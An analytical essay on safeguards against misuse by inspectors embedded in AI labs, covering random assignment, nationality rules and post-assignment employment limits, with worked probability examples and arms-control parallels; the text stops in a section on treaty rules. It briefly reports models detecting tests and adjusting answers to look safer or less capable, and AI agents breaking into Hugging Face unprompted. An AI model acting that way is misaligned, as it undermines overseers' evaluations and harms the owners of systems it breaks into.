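# Safeguards against inspectors misusing their access to AI labs: random assignment, nationality rules and limits on later employment

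## What inspectors inside AI labs can see and how they could misuse it

An inspector of an AI lab is an outsider given internal access to a company developing advanced AI in order to check it. A state, an international body or a private evaluation organisation may send the inspector. Any inspector gains knowledge that the lab's competitors and some foreign governments would like to have, and influence over what everyone else concludes about the lab. Three safeguards against misuse of this knowledge and influence apply to the inspectors themselves. Random assignment sends them to labs by lot, nationality rules limit eligibility by citizenship, and post-assignment commitments bind them after they leave, for instance by barring them from jobs at competing companies.

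### The September 2026 pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing AI development. Amodei (2026) asked every leading AI company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. As a precedent he cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same pledge that day, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

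An embedded evaluator is an inspector from an independent organisation who works inside a lab for weeks or months. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive such access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, on terms that Mowshowitz considers weaker than Altman's pledge.

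Outside evaluators already worked with the leading labs, but on what Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, describes as a limited, precarious and often remote basis. Until recently, they often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this was not enough. First, a lab uses its models internally long before it sells them, so a dangerous model could do harm before any outsider has tested it. Second, much of the risk depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere the model runs, and testing the model alone will not reveal gaps in those procedures. Third, models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

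Apollo is an evaluation organisation and has an interest in this conclusion. But O'Brien's policy report *Evaluation Awareness* largely agrees on the last point, that some models can tell a test from real use and adjust their answers to look safer or less capable. The argument gained weight in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had, unprompted, broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI models. According to Apollo Research, the problem arose much earlier in development than when outsiders used to test.

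### What employee-level access exposes

Evaluators with "employee-like" access don't necessarily see everything. Anthropic gives them the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, says assessors get only some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with the researchers and engineers involved.

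Some of the secrets in that list are so large that nobody could take them without copying files, while others can be stated in a sentence and could be memorized.

| What an inspector may come across | Can a person carry it away in memory? |
|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model | No. A leading model has far too many of them to memorise |
| Source code and training data | Not in bulk, though a person can remember the idea behind a piece of code or where useful data came from |
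| Training methods | Largely yes: which technique worked, which one failed, roughly how much computing power a run took |
| Unreleased results | Yes: a test score, a serious failure, an ability that nobody outside knows about |
| Plans | Yes: a release date, a change of research direction |
| Staff conversations | Yes, in substance |

Controls on devices and networks protect the items at the top of this table well but do little for those at the bottom. A lab can block a file transfer but cannot check what a visitor remembers, though it can limit what the visitor learns in the first place. Evaluation organisations also limit what their own staff learn. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information within a closed group. The policy mainly addresses leaks in conversation and through computer systems,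 but METR adds that limiting who knows what also lowers the risk from its own people.

A lab can restrict inspectors' access only so far before the visit loses its purpose. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026) that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them nothing, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". If he is right, inspectors learn the most from talking to staff, and those conversations are also what they can most easily remember and repeat.

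Chiodo also wants an audit team to have the same roles as the development team. People with those skills are scarce, and they are the people a competing lab would most like to hire. An evaluator can also learn the secrets of two competitors without changing jobs. Apollo Research sees it as an advantage that outside evaluators can bring rare expertise together and share it with several developers. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

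Lab employees already know the kinds of things an inspector would learn, and labs accept that risk. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon, who publicly resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei's essay, had researched the early stage of model training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and people don't generally regard such a career as espionage. A handful of evaluators adds little to the number of people who know a lab's methods. But a lab has less control over inspectors than over employees. It recruits and pays its employees and can dismiss them, whereas an inspector must answer to someone else for the inspection to be worth anything.

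### Spying and steering

Misuse of this access takes two forms. The first is spying, in which an inspector passes what they learned on the assignment to a competitor or a state, or uses it while working there. Suppose an evaluator learns that the host lab, the company under inspection, spent months on a promising training method and gave it up. A year later the evaluator joins a competitor and advises it not to try that method. The evaluator has passed on no files and may hardly think of this as a betrayal, but the competitor has saved months of work that the host lab had to do.

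Steering means using the assignment to push the findings or the lab's decisions towards an outcome the inspector or a sponsor wants. For example, an evaluator whose funder wants a product delayed might describe an ambiguous test result as a serious warning sign.

Inspectors have considerable room to bias their findings because the science of assessing AI risk is unsettled. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. A biased evaluation may therefore be harder to detect than a misstated bank balance, because it may not contradict any document and an honest colleague might reach the same judgement from the same evidence.

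An evaluator could also steer findings in the lab's favour, for example because they hope to work there. A milder form of this bias is unintentional. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Such capture is not strictly an abuse, since the auditor wants no particular result, but it biases findings in the same way, and an outsider could rarely tell it from deliberate steering.

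### Real abuse and suspected abuse

A safeguard can reduce actual spying or steering by inspectors without changing how much of it labs and the public believe occurs, and the reverse is also possible.

There is very little evidence about actual abuse by embedded evaluators. The first team at Anthropic started in the autumn of 2026, and a few months is too short a period to estimate a rate. Attacks by outsiders on evaluators are better documented. METR (2026) disclosed two such incidents involving its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, and it treats both cases as near misses. The incidents give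 labs a reason to care about an evaluator's computer security, which is a separate problem from the evaluator's honesty and would not have been solved by rules about which person goes to which lab.

While labs admit evaluators voluntarily, a lab can narrow or end that access over a worry about one evaluator's former employer or foreign ties, without any evidence of misuse. A lab that simply dislikes scrutiny could use the same worry as a pretext. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes making embedded evaluators part of AI legislation, which might take away companies' choice over whether to admit them.

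A dispute at OpenAI shows how sensitive contact with outside evaluators already is, although it concerns the lab's own staff and the two sides disagree about what happened. The company fired three safety researchers, who had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and spoke of a "significant breach of trust". The researchers said that working with external safety groups was part of their jobs (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*, 2026) and accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Whoever is right, employees who watched this happen may be more careful about what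 they tell evaluators, in which case evaluators who depend on conversations will learn less.

Suspicion of inspectors can also discredit a report before it is written. Four days after Amodei's essay, and a month before Anthropic announced that METR's team had started, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges relied partly on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts some lab staff. Under the independence rules for accountants, Gyges argues, METR would probably have to step aside. This argument does not depend on METR ever having softened a finding. A reader who accepts it will discount a favourable report on Anthropic even if the report is accurate. Readers could likewise suspect an unfavourable report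 of bias against Anthropic if its author has links to a competitor.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Access that lets an inspector verify a lab's promises may also reveal the lab's secrets, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Suppose a lab promises to keep its training runs below a certain amount of computing power. An inspector could confirm this from the hardware records, but not from a summary written by the lab, which could be made up. The records would also show the inspector how much computing power the lab has and how it uses it. Anthropic says that this sort of information about computing power and training is too commercially sensitive to publish, and that other safety-relevant material could help malicious actors.

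Anthropic gets around the problem by showing evaluators what it cannot show the public. Under the principle Apollo Research describes, an independent party examines the sensitive material and reports only the conclusion. This protects the secrets better than publication would, because only a few people learn them, but the public has to take the evaluators' word. Cotra objects that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose grounds stay hidden. Both the secrecy of the material and the reliability of the conclusion depend on the inspector's discretion and honesty.

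Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have secrets to protect from labs, above all the test questions they hold back. A lab that learned the questions could train its model to pass. An evaluator therefore has reason to avoid working entirely on the host lab's terms, which complicates the most obvious security measures.

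### Controls on access and safeguards on people

Those measures mostly control access. The plainest example is the supervised device, a lab-owned computer on which the lab can record what the inspector does. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Read-only access lets an inspector look at code or records without changing them. Redaction removes sensitive passages from a report before publication. Anthropic has kept the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Edwards doubts that this distinction will last, because she expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine technical safeguards meant to protect both the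 evaluators and the lab's data when outsiders carry out evaluations remotely.

Such controls make it hard to copy a model or tamper with a system, but they do not stop inspectors from remembering what they saw, and they do little to constrain inspectors' judgement. Redaction can even make steering harder to detect if it removes the evidence a reader would need to check a conclusion. Safeguards on the inspectors themselves might address these remaining risks.

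**Random assignment** means choosing by lot which inspector goes to which lab. If the draw is not rigged, a government cannot count on placing its agent in the lab it wants to spy on, and a lab cannot pick an inspector it expects to be lenient. Random assignment does not limit what inspectors can learn once they are inside.

**A nationality rule** admits or excludes inspectors by citizenship, usually on the theory that a state has more influence over its own citizens than over those of other states. A related measure, the right of refusal, lets the inspected party reject specific inspectors for their nationality or other reasons.

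**A post-assignment commitment** is an inspector's binding promise about later conduct, such as keeping secrets or not joining a competing effort. It often comes with a cooling-off period, a fixed time during which the former inspector may not take certain jobs. Former inspectors still know what they learned, so the promise works only to the extent that someone can detect and penalize a breach, or that the knowledge goes out of date before the period ends.

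## How each safeguard is supposed to work, with worked examples

### Random assignment

Random assignment prevents a government from choosing which lab its agent inspects, but the agent may still be sent to the lab the government wanted by chance. The likelihood depends on how many inspectors are in the pool and how many are sent to that lab.

Suppose 40 vetted inspectors include 2 who are disloyal, and 5 labs are each randomly assigned 4 inspectors, leaving 20 unassigned. The chance that both disloyal inspectors are among the 36 not sent to a given lab is (36/40) × (35/39), or about 81%, so at least one reaches that lab about 19% of the time. Without random assignment, a sponsor able to arrange postings could make it nearly certain that a disloyal inspector reaches the lab.

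Random assignment does much less to stop a spy who would accept any lab. The chance that both disloyal inspectors are among the 20 people without a post, and so stay out of all five labs, is (20/40) × (19/39), or about 24%. In the other 76% of draws, at least one of them gets into a lab. On average, one disloyal inspector is at work at any time, as with any other selection method that doesn't separate loyal people from disloyal ones. The 19% figure applies to a company that wants one competitor's training method. A foreign state trying to catch up with the leading American labs might be glad of access to any of them, and then 76% is the more relevant figure.

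Repeated draws weaken the protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. If the labs in the example changed their inspectors that often, drawing afresh from the same 40 people each time, a given lab would have a 47% chance of hosting a disloyal inspector within a year and a 72% chance within two. Longer assignments avoid this problem, but they give inspectors more time to make friends with the staff they are checking.

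Random assignment also makes it harder to steer a chosen inspector to a particular lab. Inspectors who depend on a lab to choose them have a reason to be lenient, since they may lose the next assignment if they write a harsh report. When inspectors are assigned by lot, leniency doesn't help them get chosen again. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this idea together with changes to the auditors' pay. Random assignment also stops a sponsor who wants damaging findings about one company from sending an ally to inspect it. But inspectors who hope for a job at the lab they inspect have the same motive to please it however they were assigned.

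### How skills and refusals shrink the pool

A single agent's chance of reaching a given lab is the number of posts there divided by the number of people eligible for them. In the example, there are 4 posts and 40 eligible people, so the chance is 10%. Anything that reduces the number of eligible people raises that chance.

Inspectors have different skills, so a random draw should match skills to posts. Suppose every team needs one expert in how models behave during training, and only 5 of the 40 inspectors qualify. Each of the five labs then gets one of these experts. If one of them is a spy, the spy has a 20% chance of being assigned to the lab their sponsor is targeting, and is certain to be assigned to some lab. A patient sponsor would therefore train its agent in whatever skill is scarcest.

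This kind of scarcity is realistic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that few organisations are qualified to do this work, and that judging whether today's methods for keeping models under control will still work on more capable ones takes expertise comparable to a senior researcher's. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to the most advanced AI. Many of them work for the labs, and only a fraction will know any given specialty.

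A lottery could assign individuals or whole organisations. Mixing individuals from different organisations would break up teams such as Apollo Research's six people at OpenAI, who work together on whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. Assigning whole organisations would keep teams together, but with only four organisations in the draw, a sponsor that had infiltrated one of them would have a 25% chance of reaching a lab that took one team.

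Rights of refusal, which some arms-control treaties give to inspected states, shrink the pool in a more worrying way, because the inspected party decides whom to remove. If the host lab strikes 20 of the 40 names before the draw, any spy left in the pool has a 20% chance of being selected instead of 10%. The lab can also tilt the team in its favor. If 10 of the 40 inspectors are lenient and 30 are strict, a team of four drawn from all of them includes one lenient inspector on average. If the lab strikes 20 strict ones, the average rises to two. With 36 strikes, the lab would be choosing the whole team. A right of refusal is therefore compatible with random selection only if the number of refusals is small and the lab uses them before the draw. If the lab could reject the result, it could demand new draws until it got a team it liked.

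### A draw that neither side can rig

If an inspection body draws inspectors' names in private, the lab may suspect that the body picked hostile inspectors, and the public may suspect that the body and the lab agreed on friendly ones. A standard cryptographic technique allows a draw that neither the body nor the lab can rig and that anyone can check afterwards.

1. The lab and the inspection body agree on a numbered list of eligible inspectors and on a public computer program that shuffles it. The program needs a starting number, and the same starting number always produces the same order. The first four names go to the first lab, the next four to the second, and so on.
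2. Each side picks a random 50-digit number and keeps it secret. It publishes only a "fingerprint" of the number, calculated with a cryptographic hash function. In practice nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the number, or find another number with the same fingerprint.
3. Once both fingerprints are public, both sides reveal their numbers. Anyone can recalculate the fingerprints and confirm that neither side switched its number.
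4. They add the two numbers and keep the last 50 digits. The result is the starting number for the shuffle.

A smaller version shows why this works. Suppose each side picks a number from 1 to 40, and they add the two and subtract 40 if the total exceeds 40. The lab picks 17 and the inspection body picks 31, so the total is 48 and the result is 8. The lab had to fix its 17 before it saw the 31. Whatever number the lab fixes, the body's 40 possible choices lead to 40 different results, so if the body chooses at random, every result is equally likely. One honest participant is enough. People who suspect the lab and the body of colluding could ask for a third participant, such as a university, to contribute a number as well. (The real numbers have to be long because with only 40 possibilities, the other side could calculate all 40 fingerprints and see which one matched.)

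The weak point is the reveal, because whoever reveals last can work out the result first and, if they dislike it, claim to have lost their number. If the parties then start again, the cheat gets a second try, which raises the chance of getting a particular agent into a particular lab from 10% to 19%. Using the honest side's number alone does not help, because the cheat can work out that result too and choose whichever of the two they prefer. The parties need either a heavy penalty for failing to reveal or a trusted outsider who holds sealed copies of both numbers and opens them if one side fails to reveal.

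Even a perfect draw cannot repair a bad list. Someone who controls which inspectors are eligible has no need to rig anything later.

### Nationality rules

A nationality rule acts on that list. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) singles out Chinese nationals at American labs as insiders who could be bribed or coerced into espionage. Coercion is easier to connect with citizenship than bribery is, because a government can threaten relatives who live under its control, while people of any nationality might take a bribe.

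How much a nationality rule achieves depends on how common spies are among the people it excludes and among their replacements. Suppose an inspection body has 100 candidates for 100 posts, and 20 of them are citizens of a rival state. To use invented figures, each of those 20 has a 1% chance of being a spy, and each of the other 80 has a 0.2% chance. The expected number of spies is 20 × 0.01 + 80 × 0.002 = 0.36. If the body excludes the 20 and fills their posts with people from the lower-risk group, the expected number falls to 100 × 0.002 = 0.20.

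That is a 44% cut, achieved by excluding a fifth of the original pool. On average, 19.8 of the 20 people excluded would have been loyal. The body turns away 125 people for each spy it avoids.

This result depends on the assumption that the rival's citizens are five times as likely to spy, which only records of real espionage could support. If they were twice as likely, the rule would reduce the expected number of spies from 0.24 to 0.20, which would hardly justify excluding a fifth of the pool. The result also assumes that the rival does nothing in response. A state that cannot place its own citizens may recruit other nationals instead, and it knows in advance whom the rule allows.

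| Illustrative case, 100 posts | Expected spies |
|---|---|
| No nationality rule | 0.36 |
| Rule in force, rival does not adapt | 0.20 |
| Rule in force, rival replaces half of its lost agents with other nationals | 0.30 |
| Rule in force, rival replaces four-fifths of them | 0.36 |
| No rule, but vetting that catches half of all spies | 0.18 |

The bottom row is included because the effort spent on exclusion could be used in other ways. Background checks that caught half of the spies in both groups would do slightly better than the nationality rule while keeping every loyal candidate. A body could do both, which would reduce the expected number of spies to 0.10 if the rival did not adapt. But checks may work less well on people whose earlier lives the checking government cannot investigate, and this is probably the best argument for considering nationality.

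In AI, the loss of skill could be far more than a fifth. According to Just Security, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This figure overstates the effect of a citizenship rule, since many of them have become American citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad. It also covers every foreign country, while a rule might exclude citizens of only one or two. Still, a rule that admitted only citizens of the host country would exclude many capable people, and their replacements may miss things.

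A nationality rule is easy to verify because anyone can check a passport, an advantage the table leaves out. A government that has to persuade its legislature to accept inspections can truthfully say that no citizen of the rival state has been inside a lab. This may calm suspicion even where it does little to prevent spying. But because the rule is so visible, it is a poor deterrent to a rival that plans ahead.

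### Post-assignment commitments

Suppose a loyal, competent inspector finishes an assignment and a competing lab calls. Whether a promise of secrecy holds at that point depends partly on the inspector's character. For someone who weighs only costs and benefits, it holds if

*p × F > G*

where *p* is the chance that someone detects the breach and can prove it, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from breaking the promise. Say that a competitor would pay $2 million for what the inspector knows and that the chance of detection is 10%. (Again, both figures are illustrations.) The penalty would have to exceed $20 million, which very few people could pay. And 10% may be generous, because a former inspector can pass on a remembered idea over lunch.

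The main reason for restricting jobs as well as disclosures is that a former inspector's job at a competing lab is hard to hide, while nobody can see an inspector's ideas being passed on. If detection is almost certain, the penalty has to be only a little larger than the gain from taking the job to deter them.

The condition does not describe everyone. Scher points out that people comply with legal prohibitions for reasons besides the expected penalty. Most inspectors would probably keep quiet because they had promised to, or because a reputation for leaking would end their careers. But an agent of a foreign state may fear no penalty if the state can bring the agent home. A ban on working for a competitor would not deter that agent, who never planned to work for one.

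A cooling-off period works by letting what an inspector knows go out of date. If a secret loses half its value every *h* months, the share left after *t* months is (1/2) raised to the power *t/h*. With a half-life of six months, a 12-month cooling-off period leaves a quarter of the value. The result is sensitive to the half-life, as a few invented cases show.

| Half-life of the secret | Value left after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
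|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% × 50% = 25% | 6% | under 1% |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 12 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 24 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |

Real secrets do not all lose value this way. A release date loses all its value on the day of the release. A test score becomes outdated when the next model appears. Knowing that an expensive line of research failed may save a competitor money for years. A single fixed period will therefore be too long for most of what an inspector learned and too short for some of it. The period should also start when the inspector's access ends, even if they stay with the evaluation organisation for another year.

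As an inspector's knowledge loses value, a smaller penalty is enough to deter them from disclosing it. After 12 months, knowledge that was worth $2 million is worth $500,000. At a 10% chance of detection, the penalty for breaking the remaining promise of secrecy then has to exceed $5 million, which is still a lot of money but less than the original $20 million.

Charnock and colleagues recommend considering cooling-off periods before evaluators join a competitor of the host lab, and cite a US rule that bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from accepting paid work from banks they supervised. The precedent fits only loosely, because the banking rule is aimed at examiners who might skew their findings in the hope of a job at the bank. A rule against spying would need to keep examiners from joining the bank's competitors, which the banking rule allows. An AI inspector would have to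 accept limits on working for both the inspected lab and its competitors, and together these could cover most of the employers who want that person's skills.

Charnock and colleagues add that embedded evaluators under strong enough restrictions could in some respects pose less risk of leaking trade secrets than the lab's own employees, who may be able to move directly to a competitor. This seems right for commercial secrets, and it weakens a lab's case for refusing inspectors on these grounds if its own staff are free to leave for competitors.

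### Who takes a job that is costly to leave

A 12-month bar on later employment at a lab is a large sacrifice for someone with a standing offer from a leading lab, but not for an inspector who never intended to leave. People with such offers are often those whose technical judgement is most valuable. The restriction therefore favours applicants who are academics, late in their careers or committed to evaluation work, as well as those whom no lab would hire. It does not deter a spy on a state's payroll.

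One response is to restrict people only as far as their access requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes standards for outside audits of AI companies, recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. Where a long period would exclude too many people, it suggests that recent employees of AI companies could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while others lead the audit. That proposal covers people coming from the labs, but the same reasoning could apply to inspectors leaving their jobs. An inspector who tested one monitoring system for three weeks might wait three months, while one who read the plans for the next training run might wait a year or more.

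The other response is to pay former inspectors during the waiting period. They can still work for the evaluation organisation, teach, or do research that competes with nobody, but these jobs can pay much less than a leading lab. There are three possible sources of money to cover the difference.

The host lab benefits most from the waiting period, which protects its secrets. But if the lab paid for it, the inspector would expect money from the company under inspection. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, and it says they should hold no equity in the company they assess. Promised pay from the company would raise much the same concern. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would rule out any payment or reward that depends on the findings. A fixed sum, agreed before the assignment and owed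 regardless of the findings, would satisfy that condition, though a suspicious reader might still object.

Evaluation organisations could pay their former staff themselves, so the labs would not be involved. But many of these organisations are small nonprofits, and supporting several former employees would leave them with less money for inspections.

The easiest arrangement to defend is probably a common fund. Every inspected lab would pay in according to its size, and the fund would pay former inspectors at a set rate, without any lab knowing or deciding who receives what. In a made-up example, if 20 inspectors served at a time, 5 left each year and each received $500,000 for waiting a year before joining a lab, the fund would pay out $2.5 million a year. The labs could easily afford that, and could afford even ten times as much. The political problem is harder, because labs would have to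 agree to pay people not to work for them.

### What happens when the safeguards are used together

Random assignment and post-assignment commitments help each other in one respect. Inspectors who don't know which lab they will inspect can't promise a competitor any particular lab's secrets, so both sides have less to gain from a corrupt deal made before the assignment.

The safeguards also draw on the same limited pool of inspectors. Suppose the five labs in the first example change their inspectors every four months, and each inspector can then neither inspect nor work for a competing lab for 12 months. Each inspector now works 4 months out of 16, so keeping 20 posts filled takes 80 inspectors instead of 40. Even then, the random draw decides only which lab each inspector enters, because 60 people are still barred at each draw and the remaining 20 are all needed. A spy among those 20 is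 certain to enter some lab and has a 20% chance of being assigned to the lab they are targeting. If a nationality rule also removes a fifth of the 80, four of the 20 posts stay empty on average.

Letting inspectors return to the same lab without a wait would ease the shortage. It would also undo much of the benefit of random assignment, because the lab and its inspectors would come to know and depend on each other.

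Nationality also matters for post-assignment commitments, because an inspector who breaks one has little to fear after moving to a country that will not enforce the penalty. But citizenship is a crude measure of this risk, which depends on where inspectors live, own property and expect to work. A foreign citizen with a house and a family in California may have more to lose than a US citizen who plans to emigrate. Requiring inspectors to deposit a bond would address the problem more directly, though it would deter people without savings.

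### Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control

The examples so far have treated disloyal inspectors as exceptions. But when rival states inspect each other, an inspector who reports everything to their own government is loyal to the people who sent them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why this makes agreements so difficult in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, and the theory of the transparency-security trade-off is largely theirs.

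They argue that states rarely agree to avoid arms races because letting the other side check for compliance reveals too much. Arms races are expensive, and two states that could foresee how one would end could agree on the same outcome and save the money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why states rarely do this, because a state can always prove that it is complying by letting the other side look.

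In their model, state A bargains over disputed issues with state B, which can secretly arm. In every period A either makes an offer or resorts to a costly response, such as war or an arms build-up of its own. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to arm. A deal that B has no incentive to break has to satisfy

*δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. Arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, and success improves B's position from *V*, what it gets if caught and punished, to *W*. The left side is what B stands to lose. *S* is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of conflict. B loses its reward if the arming succeeds, because A then notices it, or if the arming fails but monitoring catches the attempt, which happens with probability *τ*. The factor *δ* discounts the future. The condition has the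 same form as the one for an inspector's promise, with the chance of a loss multiplied by its size on one side and the gain from cheating on the other.

The inequality sets a minimum for *τ*, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Inspections can always raise *τ* enough to meet it. If inspections had no other effect, the two states in the model would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

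But A's inspectors may also learn where B is weak, which would improve A's prospects in a conflict. If they learn enough, A does better by exploiting the knowledge than by keeping the deal. The security requirement is therefore a maximum level of openness. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum openness needed to deter cheating is below this maximum. For instance, if inspections must catch 60% of violations to deter cheating, but inspections that catch more than 50% reveal enough to make an attack attractive, no level of inspection works.

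Coe and Vaynman test the theory on the negotiations between the two world wars, on the Cold War and on Iraq. Iraq shows how the trade-off can mislead the watching side. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that concealed weapons work. That office also ran his personal security, at a time when the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. High-level American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A lab that turned inspectors away out of a real fear of spying could expect to be suspected in the same way.

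By contrast, negotiators of the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles settled on narrower access after early American proposals for inspections "anytime, anywhere" alarmed both governments. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Changing what inspectors could see eased the real part of the trade-off, but another part was an excuse. Soviet leaders had concluded that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country.

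### Do the three safeguards ease the trade-off?

Coe and Vaynman's model has no individual inspectors. Whatever monitoring reveals goes straight to the other state. This is a fair simplification for agreements between two states. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* finds that the parties inspected each other directly in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral arms-control agreements.

When the other side's government sends the inspectors, the three safeguards do almost nothing to prevent spying. Random assignment does not help if all 40 inspectors report to the same government. A cooling-off period comes too late, because that government learns what the inspectors know while they are still in the job. A nationality rule that excluded the other side's citizens would protect the secrets, but the other side would then have to trust findings from inspectors it did not send.

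The safeguards are more useful where a third party does the inspecting and reports only whether the state is complying, an arrangement Coe and Vaynman suggest as a possible solution. They note that states might not trust such a body because it may be partial or the other side may infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War. Random assignment makes partiality harder to arrange. It is less useful against infiltration when there is only one country to inspect, because almost every posting would suit a spy. Nationality rules target infiltration, but the rival can respond by recruiting people the rules allow. Penalties and limits on later employment can deter an inspector who is tempted by money, but are much less effective against one who works for a state.

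A safeguard can also make matters worse. Suppose a deal requires inspections that catch at least 60% of violations, and vetting and penalties reduce leaks enough that a state can safely accept inspections that catch 65%. A deal is then possible. If a nationality rule then excludes some of the most skilled inspectors, those who remain might catch only 55% with the same access, because less skilled inspectors have to see more to learn as much, and a deal would no longer be possible.

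Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are more like neutral third parties than a rival's inspectors, because they don't sell competing models. The main danger is that an individual evaluator will take secrets to a company that does, and a cooling-off period is well suited to reducing that risk. But at AI companies, it is unusually hard to examine the evidence without also seeing secrets. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies and found that arms control agreements almost never emerged in what they call the "dead zone", where civilian and military versions look alike and the technology is widely used. In these cases, inspectors must look closely to detect violations, which also exposes them to other secrets.

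AI seems to fit that description, with one partial exception. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a large computing cluster is easier to observe because it is a physical installation that draws a lot of power. Its use is harder to observe, since the same machines may serve research, commercial products and military programmes. Daley writes that "'trust the inspector' is not a security architecture", and wants monitoring systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what left the building.

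Software might do some of this better than people can. An article in Lawfare notes that both sides can examine a program to confirm that it keeps and transmits only what the task requires, which nobody can do with a human inspector. However, many such tools are not ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the approaches they reviewed need years of research, and that more physical access can often replace them in the meantime. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful about existing hardware for some agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*, but they also expect states to combine imperfect tools. While people have to stand in for missing technology, the choice of inspectors will matter more.

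AI Frontiers argues that labs already lose so many secrets through staff turnover, publication and theft that admitting inspectors would change little. If so, labs can safely give inspectors more access than they think, and even weak safeguards might be enough. But the argument depends on how soon the secrets would get out anyway. If a method would reach competitors within six months, an inspector who leaks it on the first day could still give it to them up to six months early. A lab that expects to get better at keeping secrets also won't want to weigh the risk from inspectors against how much it leaks now.

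## Nationality and refusal of inspectors in arms control: the rules and the disputes

Governments have negotiated over who may inspect their nuclear plants and missile factories for more than sixty years. Some treaties bar a rival's citizens from inspection teams, while others admit only those citizens. The treaties nearly agree on refusal, since an inspected state can usually reject a named inspector without giving a reason. None of the main treaties selects inspectors at random.

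### The treaty rules side by side

The oldest rules still in wide use come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, from the early 1970s, is the template for the IAEA's agreements with individual states. The Additional Protocol, an optional extension from 1997, gives inspectors wider access. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its protocol contains a full set of inspection rules.

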